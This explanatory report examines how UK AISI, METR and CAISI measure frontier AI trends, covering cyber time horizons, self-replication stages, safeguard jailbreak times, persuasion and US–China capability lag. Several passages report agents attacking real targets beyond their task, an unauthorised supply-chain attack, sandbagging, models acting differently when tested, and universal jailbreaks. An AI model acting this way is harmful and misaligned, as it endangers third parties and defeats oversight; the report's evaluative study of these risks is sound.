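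AISI's blog lists no new cyber capability scores between late July and 26 October 2026, so the July figures predate the newest models. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations, outside the task they had been set, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its testing, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

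### Autonomy and loss of control

The best-known autonomy result is that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to 42%. AISI gives models well-defined programming tasks and groups the tasks by how long experts estimated they would take: up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and more than an hour.

This is a real series, but the top group has no upper limit on task length. It would include both a 70-minute task and a ten-hour one, so the 42% doesn't measure how long a task a model could complete. A well-defined task is also easier than much of what programmers do at work, where they may first have to find out what the client wants.

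AISI's other main autonomy test concerns *self-replication*, in which an AI system makes copies of itself and keeps them running on other computers. AISI built a benchmark, RepliBench, that splits this into separate skills. One task is to buy computing time from a cloud provider, and another is to pass the identity checks that financial companies require of new customers.

The Trends Report uses 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two closed models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These evaluations have no human comparison group.

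The average hides large differences between the stages. The UK AI Security Institute gives the best score by any model at each stage in the third quarter of 2025:

- obtaining a model's weights: 80%;
- obtaining computing power: 84%;
- copying itself onto that computing power: 46%;
- keeping the copy running there: 70%.

AISI says models do well at the early stages but struggle at the later ones, including the last. The 70% fits this description less well than the 46% does, although the 70% is only the top model's score.

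To replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete all four stages in order without anyone noticing. As a rough illustration, if one model had the best score at every stage, and each score were its chance of passing that stage, it would complete all four about 22% of the time (0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70). Even this overstates the danger, because AISI's tasks are simplified versions of the real actions and the calculation leaves out the risk of detection. AISI considers models of that period unlikely to succeed outside a controlled environment.

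AISI also looked for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models can do this when told to, including open-weight models several generations old. To check whether they also do it unprompted, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests. The monitor found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. The search relied on the reasoning that models write down, so it would miss a model that left out its intentions. This was a single check, so it doesn't show a trend over time.

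#### From ability to behaviour

The software figure is out of date. In May 2026, AISI cited METR results in which the length of software tasks that models can complete doubled about every four months.

AISI's August 2026 incident is more direct evidence of a loss of control than a high RepliBench score. RepliBench scores show what models can do when a tester asks them to, whereas in the incident agents took harmful actions against real targets without being asked. The incident involved a small number of test runs and no self-replication. AISI's later investigation, which it lists under 23 October 2026, looked at why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its target through software or services that the target depends on.

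AISI has also begun to test for this behaviour directly. In results published on 28 September, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These results could start a useful series, because they compare how successive models from one company behave when nobody has told them to attack. Other AISI tests from 2026 examined whether agents can break out of closed test environments and whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

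### Safeguards

AISI measures safeguards by how long its specialists take to defeat them. The specialists pose as attackers and look for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on many kinds of forbidden requests. They have always found one, so the time it took is more informative than whether they succeeded.

In the Trends Report's main comparison, a specialist took 10 minutes to break an older system's defences against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break a newer system's, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well, with the older system complying with 98% of harmful requests and the newer one with 89%. The specialist could use a public weakness against the older system but needed a new technique for the newer one.

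Two systems don't make a time series. The comparison shows that at least one company's product was much better defended than at least one earlier product, and AISI's other measurements show how much depends on which systems one picks:

- **Company.** Among recent frontier models, one took 30 minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse, and another more than ten times as long.
- **Type of request.** On a single model, specialists needed five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request.
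- **Open or closed weights.** An open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

A cautious conclusion from these numbers is that a few companies had put a lot of work into safeguards against one type of danger, not that safeguards in general had improved quickly or barely changed. AISI also thinks that companies' effort explains most of the variation in how well models resist attacks. With the security company Gray Swan AI, it compared models' scores on GPQA, a widely used science test, with how often attacks on them succeeded. GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so more capable models aren't automatically safer.

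Expert hours are an informative unit because attacks take time, but the number of hours depends on the expert. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. A specialist who has already broken several similar systems might need less time, which would make a newer system look weaker than it is. The measure also doesn't show whether the answers were correct or whether a beginner could have used them.

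AISI argues that imperfect safeguards are useful because they give defenders time to prepare. Once a frontier model has a dangerous ability, the cost of building another model with the same ability usually falls quickly, and some of the later models will have weak safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which the ability becomes cheap and widely available. The argument is sound, but the delay lasts only until a comparable open-weight model appears.

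In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of the searching, the hours a human specialist would need are no longer a good measure of the effort an attack takes.

Safeguards on open-weight models remained weak. UK AISI reported in July that safeguards had barely hindered its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks.

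One possible defence for open models is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Trends Report mentioned early evidence that this could work. In October 2026, AISI reported on a test in open-weight protein models. The filtering was effective and largely preserved the models' other abilities, but someone determined to restore the missing knowledge might be able to do so with further training.

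### Persuasion and public use

The rest of the Trends Report is more about people than models. In AISI's persuasion trials, participants gave their views on political issues before and after a conversation with a language model, and AISI compared the change with that in a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect. For two open models, the most effective training raised persuasive impact by more than three percentage points.

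AISI's chart under the heading "increasing with scale" plots persuasiveness against the amount of computing power used in training, so it doesn't show a trend over time. Developers have tended to use more computing power over the years, so persuasiveness has probably increased too, but the trials don't measure how fast.

The trials also found that changes that make a model more persuasive can make it less accurate. Telling models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence was the most effective instruction for changing minds, but it lowered the share of their claims that were accurate. The effect of size is less clear. AISI writes that scale can reduce accuracy, but among the open models it trained itself, larger ones were more accurate. The closed models varied widely in accuracy, and some of the newest were no more accurate than much smaller models.

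Whether this matters in an election depends on how people use chatbots. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI then ran experiments in which people researched political issues with a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent.

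This is reassuring about people who look for information, but it applies less well to someone talking to a model instructed to change their mind, which is what the persuasion trials tested. AISI notes that other studies have found more harmful effects. Its summary refers to "increasing use of AI to research political issues", but one survey around one election can't show an increase.

#### Emotional use

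In a separate survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the British census, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. The UK AI Security Institute reports that 4% did so every day, 8% every week and the other 21% less often. Most of these users turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT, and few used apps designed for companionship.

AISI also studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a companion app. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate of about 33 an hour. Many people described anxiety, trouble sleeping or other symptoms that resembled withdrawal. These posts show that some users depend heavily on the app, but people who post on a fan forum during an outage are likely to be among the most attached. The census-based survey is a much better guide to the population, though it didn't measure dependence.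 Both studies are snapshots. AISI could track changes over time by repeating the survey each year with the same questions.

#### Tools for financial agents

The evidence on financial agents covers a short period. AISI looked at 27,899 public listings of *MCP servers*, programs that connect an AI model to outside tools and data, and identified more than 1,000 that dealt with finance. A language model, with human review, sorted these into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a tool only reads data such as share prices from a trusted source. At the two highest, it can act, for example by transferring cryptocurrency or operating a computer without restrictions.

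Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of newly published servers allowed agents to act, with the sharpest increase in the last month. The eight monthly readings measure the same quantity, so they form a series. But they count published tools, which may have no users, and AISI didn't check whether the tools could do what their publishers claimed. Its summary concludes that people increasingly entrust agents with activities such as transferring assets, which is more than this evidence shows.

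In spring 2026 AISI published a much larger analysis, covering 177,000 agent tools across many kinds of task, to find out what agents do in practice. The total isn't directly comparable with the earlier count of listings, because one server can offer several tools. In its other 2026 work on how AI affects people, AISI studied new questions, such as whether systems say they are AI when users ask, and how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user.

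## How test results become a trend line

Each point on AISI's capability charts combines many attempts by one model into a single number. The biology exam has more than 280 questions, and a model normally attempts each one ten times, so a point represents about 2,800 graded answers. AISI's choices in turning those answers into a published curve affect how high the curve sits and how steep it looks.

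### From runs to a score

AISI first works out the model's success rate on each task, so a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts gets 0.3. It then averages these rates over all the tasks. To show how far the average might move with a different set of similar tasks, the UK AI Security Institute calculates a *standard error*:

standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the task success rates, which measures how widely they spread around their average.

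Suppose a test has five tasks and a model's success rates on them are 0.3, 0.9, 0, 0.6 and 0.7. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.5. Dividing that by four (one less than the number of tasks) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.35. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of about 0.16. The model's score is 50%, with a range of about 18% to 82% at two standard errors either way. With 70 tasks and the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.04.

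The n in the formula is the number of tasks, not attempts, and extra attempts add little precision. In the five-task example, even unlimited attempts would only reduce the standard error from about 0.16 to 0.15, because most of the spread comes from differences in task difficulty. Repeated attempts at one task also tend to have the same result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed test data from the non-profit METR and found that in 83% of cases, a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. A standard statistical model that assumes attempts are independent predicted about 60%.

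AISI's formula also treats the tasks as independent. If ten tasks involve the same type of website flaw, a model that has learned to exploit it may pass all ten, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. AISI has published a more elaborate method, HiBayES, that accounts for such grouping, but the Trends Report uses the simple formula unless a caption states otherwise. Neither method covers mistakes that affect every task alike, such as lenient grading, which would raise the score without widening the error bar.

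### The best-so-far line

AISI's step lines track the best score so far, so they suit a government that wants to know what the most capable available system can do. But a lucky score stays on the line until another model beats it.

Taking the highest of several noisy scores pushes the trend line up. If ten models would all succeed exactly half the time in the long run, and chance typically moves each measured score by about two percentage points, the highest of the ten scores will average about 53%. On 70 tasks with ten attempts each, luck between attempts would typically move a score by at most about two points. On only eight tasks, the number at expert level in AISI's comparison set, it could move a score by nearly three times as much.

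The effect is small compared with a rise from 9% to 50%. It matters more for the latest step on a chart, where a model that beats the record by two or three points may not actually be better. It could also steepen the curve slightly if AISI tested more models in later years, because a lucky high score is more likely when more models are tested.

### Why the points sit at release dates

AISI plots models by release date, even where it tested a later version. This keeps testing delays out of the trend. Test dates depend partly on the institute's backlog and on when the company gave access. If AISI tested a model released in March in October, a chart by test date would show the ability arriving seven months late.

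Some early models are also no longer available to test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) could not test OpenAI's original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They tested the closest available versions and plotted the results at the original dates, rather than leave a gap at the start of the curve. Such substitutions may understate progress, a possibility AISI acknowledges in its own charts.

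### Scores relative to experts

For chemistry and biology, AISI divides the difference between the model's score and the experts' score by the experts' score:

relative score = (model − experts) / experts

The experts scored 38% on the biology exam, so a perfect score would be plotted at (1 − 0.38) / 0.38, or about +1.63, and no model can go higher. As models approach this limit, the curve has to flatten, even if their knowledge of biology is growing as fast as before.

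The limit differs between tests. In chemistry, where the experts got 48%, it is about +1.08. A model that got 90% on both exams would appear at +1.37 in biology and only +0.88 in chemistry, so a reader could easily conclude that it was worse at chemistry. On the biology troubleshooting questions, the best models had reached almost +0.9 out of a possible +1.27, leaving less than a fifth of the marks to gain. The practical limit may be lower if some questions have disputed answers.

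These charts also depend on how well the expert group scored. If a different group of biologists had scored 42%, every point on the curve would be lower. The best models of 2025, which scored about 61%, would be at about +0.45 instead of +0.6.

### The time horizon

A *time horizon* measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. In principle it has no upper limit if testers keep making longer tasks. METR introduced the method in March 2025, and AISI applied it to its own cyber tasks in the Trends Report.

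METR starts by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. Models then attempt the same tasks several times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 20 minutes is as large as the step from one hour to two. The formula, rearranged from the one in the paper, is:

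p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the probability of success and t is the time a person needs. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

For a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

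The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's odds on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

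To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the slope gives their length. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They estimated the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing tasks and attempts and recalculating the doubling time for each one. The 95% interval ran from 166 to 240 days.

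### Endpoints and the eight-month figure

The Trends Report states that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI puts the doubling time at roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", meaning progress was at least that fast.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the first few models. Going from 5 minutes to 60 is a twelvefold increase, or about 3.6 doublings, which over 29 months is one doubling every eight months. If the starting point was 10 minutes, the increase is only sixfold, or 2.6 doublings, and the doubling time is about 11 months. An error in the endpoint also changes the result. If the increase was from 5 minutes to 90, the doubling time would be seven months.

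A line fitted through all the models gives a steadier estimate than a calculation from two of them. But there were few capable models in 2023, and because they sit at one end of the line, they affect its slope the most. Their horizons were a few minutes long, so a seemingly trivial difference, such as five minutes on a task, can change the estimated pace by a third.

### AISI's revised estimate for cyber

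In February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first *reasoning models* appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. AISI published the estimate that May and compared it with its November 2025 figure of eight months. The horizon grows almost sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, compared with about 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight.

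The new estimate uses the 80% horizon. It caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, so that results for different models stay comparable. On this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The move from 50% to 80% probably doesn't explain the shorter doubling time, because the November estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both levels. The choice of period may explain some of it. The Trends Report's cyber chart starts in early 2023, and a line that begins in late 2024 leaves out the slower early part.

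AISI checked whether any one model was responsible for the result by recalculating the doubling time without each model in turn. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is useful evidence, but the range isn't a full margin of error. AISI tested every model on the same tasks, so the check doesn't show how different tasks would affect the result.

Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because they passed almost everything. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, and Mythos Preview did so on all six. The method needs failures to find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%. Without them, the horizon could be just above the longest task's 12 hours or far beyond it, and AISI's error bars for these two models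 extend far upwards.

The cap on tokens also affects the pace. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that, for models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. That shortens the doubling time by a little over a third. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, which raised the horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14. The gain from larger budgets is well supported, but the exact horizon is not, because 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May and so comes from extending the fitted curve past the data.

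AISI also compared its result with METR's software tasks and found a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. Getting similar results from different tasks makes it less likely that AISI's cyber exercises are unusual. However, the two organisations used the same method and many of the same models, so a flaw in the method could affect both results.

METR's own figures show how much the starting date matters. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its trend with an enlarged set of tasks:

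| Estimate | Tasks | Models released | Success level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | since 2023 | 50% | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | since 2024 | 50% | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| AISI, using METR's data | Software | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
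| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber | early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 8 months at most |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |

METR's trend at the 50% success level tends to be faster when the period it covers starts later. We would expect this if progress had sped up, but shorter periods also contain fewer models and rely more on the longest tasks, which are the hardest to measure. A doubling time is therefore of little use without its dates and success level.

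### Uncertain human times

The method depends on knowing how long tasks take people, and testers have often had to estimate those times. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks. METR had human times for 148 of the 169 tasks in its original study, but in January 2026 it had them for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

The time estimates are rough. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) concluded that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true time. It also expected most of the longest estimates to be too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

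A time horizon also depends on whose time one measures. In Kwa and colleagues' test of some of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR's horizons correspond to the time a capable newcomer needs, so someone who knows the project could do the work in a two-hour horizon in much less than two hours.

METR's main reply is that the growth rate holds even when these errors make the horizons wrong. If every task really took twice as long as recorded, a rise from 5 minutes to 60 would become a rise from 10 minutes to 120. Both are twelvefold, so the doubling time is the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this argument by carrying the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while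 a consistent error the size of the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

This defence is convincing for errors that affect all tasks equally, but less so if long tasks are wrong by more than short ones. If the tasks rated at 60 minutes really take 30, the rise from 5 minutes is sixfold rather than 12-fold, and the doubling time is 11 months rather than eight. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to better people. They would finish faster than an ordinary professional, so those tasks would be rated too short and growth would look too slow.

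In a reply to critics for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors accepts part of this point. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length should barely change the long-run trend. But most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The same caution applies to AISI's change from eight months to 4.7, because AISI has only a few human completion times for its six longest tasks.

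### Too few long tasks

When a model can do nearly every task in the suite, its time horizon depends on a handful of tasks. METR gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. The figure was just over seven hours without the roughly 15% of tasks that were publicly available. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the difference came mainly from a few research-engineering tasks that suited this model.

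The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. METR tried a range of reasonable alternatives, and some reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. It had also just corrected a fitting mistake that made the curves too shallow, which had inflated some horizons. The correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. Most of these changes fall within METR's published error bars, which were already wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

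Changing the tasks can alter both the trend and the individual horizons. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR considers the new suite better and sees the change as a natural result of not having strict rules for selecting tasks.

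Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty. METR's enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper limit on the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. AISI doesn't use its cyber ranges as extra long tasks for the time horizon because it has too few.

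### What a doubling means

Even with perfect measurements, two doublings might not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian used the models' results to estimate how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI, then compared these estimates with how long the tasks take humans. Longer tasks were harder overall, but difficulty hardly changed between two minutes and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

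The Trends Report's cyber curve rises from under ten minutes to over an hour, passing through much of this range. If AISI's cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch, part of the growth in that period was easier than the curve implies. Nguyen and Fithian studied software tasks, not cyber tasks, so this is only a possibility. They don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's data. When they plotted a direct estimate of each model's ability, without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

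Researchers also disagree about the shape of the line. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that steady doubling and an accelerating curve fit the later data equally well. With steady doubling, the horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, compared with between mid-2028 and early 2032 for one of the accelerating curves. The same analysis puts METR's 80% horizons about ten times too high, whereas METR's own alternatives mostly raised them. The level of the 80% horizon, which AISI now uses, is evidently far from settled. AISI describes its exponential as an imperfect model and not a prediction.

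### Narrow sets of tasks

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. In one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, a rough guide to the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model would succeed, so a time horizon may have no clear meaning for work like that.

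The tasks in these suites also have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. AI companies train their models extensively on such problems, so the models may be better at them than at ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues tested for this gap by scoring METR's tasks for "messiness", for example whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. This supports applying the growth rate to more than the tidiest tasks, although even METR's messier tasks were self-contained and scored automatically.

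METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but thought much more work was needed.

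AISI has not expanded its cyber suite into open-ended work in a comparable way, and it limits its claim to cyber tasks similar to those in the suite. The 4.7-month doubling time is good evidence that models were rapidly getting better at such tasks. It can't be applied to attacks on defended networks, let alone to biology or persuasion, for which AISI has published no time horizons.

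## How many months behind: comparing groups of models

Measuring a model's time horizon requires knowing how long each task takes a person. CAISI needed a scale that would also work for multiple-choice science questions and competition mathematics, where nobody has recorded those times. It uses a method from educational testing that gives each model a single ability score, then looks for an earlier American model with a similar score. The number of months between the two models' releases is the *capability lag*.

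### From test answers to an ability score

*Item response theory* (IRT) estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

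p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty and 0% as it falls further below.

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit a grid of results. If only the strongest models solve a task, the task gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. The models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model took tests A and B and a new one took B and C, their results on B link the two models. This let CAISI put 35 models on one scale using 16 benchmarks, even though it had stopped giving some of the older benchmarks to new models.

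In May 2026 the benchmarks covered five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain had equal weight, as did each benchmark within a domain. Otherwise, a cyber benchmark with 285 challenges would have counted far more than a mathematics benchmark with 30 problems.

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task:

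ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%. The same 460 points look different on other tasks:

- if V4 solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time;
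- if V4 solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99% of the time.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference is between about 420 and 500 points, which corresponds to odds 11 to 18 times as high.

The 14-fold difference in odds applies to individual tasks, not to a benchmark's average score. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which V4 solves 2%, 50% and 98% of the time. GPT-5.5 would solve them about 22%, 93% and 99.9% of the time, raising the average from 50% to 72%. This is only 2.6 times the odds, because the easiest task leaves almost no room for improvement and the hardest is still difficult for both models. CAISI's results follow this pattern. On its cyber benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of tasks and V4 an estimated 32%, which is about five times the odds.

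### From points to months

CAISI turns the score into a lag by finding an earlier American model with similar performance and comparing release dates. V4 Pro, released in late April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so V4 is about eight months behind.

CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's frontier models. A model counts as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The horizontal distance between the two lines gives a lag that depends less on any one pair of models. On the May 2026 chart, CAISI found that the American line tended to lead by roughly eight months.

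The confidence interval around V4's score makes little difference to this result. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. An error of 28 points would therefore change the estimated lag by about two weeks. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tests, which the interval doesn't cover.

The conversion also depends on how fast American models are improving. If their pace doubled, a constant lag of eight months would mean a gap of 920 points instead of 460. Chinese models could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grew much larger.

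### CAISI's assessments from 2025 to 2026

Only two of CAISI's five published assessments of Chinese models support a lag in months:

| Published | Chinese model | Result against American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and two older models | Behind on almost every benchmark | Not stated |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | Not stated |
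| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| July 2026, with AISI | Kimi K3 (cyber only) | Far behind the leading models | Not stated |

In the September 2025 evaluation, NIST measured the gap by tasks solved. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, for example by sending phishing emails in a simulated office.

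Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Kimi did much better in mathematics, scoring 93.1% on one competition benchmark, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. On all three cyber and software benchmarks, Kimi scored below Anthropic's Opus 4, which was already more than five months old. This suggests, roughly, a lag of more than five months on agent tasks.

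The lags for GLM-5.2 are differences between release dates. Z.ai released the model in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber, so the two results can differ without contradicting each other.

GLM-5.2's security results were better than those of earlier Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent, and none succeeded. Software-generated attacks tailored to GLM-5.2 did work, but they took more attempts than such attacks took against other open models and fewer than against the American closed ones. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American models.

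UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve developing exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. These results support the ranking, but one type of task isn't enough to estimate how many months behind Kimi K3 is in cyber overall.

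### Waiting for a match

AISI's Trends Report approached the question from the other direction. For each leading closed model, the UK AI Security Institute counted the months until an open model first matched or beat it. With data from outside groups, this gave two estimates of the lag at the end of 2025:

- four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, using eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, languages and reasoning;
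- eight months on METR's time horizons, which AISI calls an upper bound.

AISI suggests two reasons for the difference. Developers behind the frontier may put more effort into well-known benchmarks like those in the index, or open models may have more trouble with long tasks.

When AISI made its charts, open models had not yet matched some closed models, and leaving those out makes the lag look shorter. Suppose open models matched one closed model after four months and another after five, but still hadn't matched a third after nine. The two completed waits average 4.5 months, but the average for all three must be at least six. AISI marked the unmatched models with dotted lines, which helps readers see the problem but doesn't remove it. Gaps in testing can make the lag look longer, because if nobody tested the first open model to match a closed one, the wait appears to last until the next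 matching model that was tested.

CAISI avoids the problem of unmatched models by starting with the Chinese model and looking back, because almost any new model will resemble some older American one. This measures how long ago American models reached the Chinese model's level of ability, but it can't show how long today's American lead will last.

AISI used the same backward method for its own cyber tests in July 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For open models released between January and September 2025, its unpublished tests had given a lag of six to ten months. The separate results were:

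| Open model | Short cyber tasks | Long simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | As far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

V4's result on the long attacks doesn't fit the headline range. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was already behind the cyber frontier when Anthropic released it, so V4 was more than seven months behind on this test. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. A fairer summary would be that the best open model was four to seven months behind, and that V4 was five months behind on short tasks and further behind on long ones.

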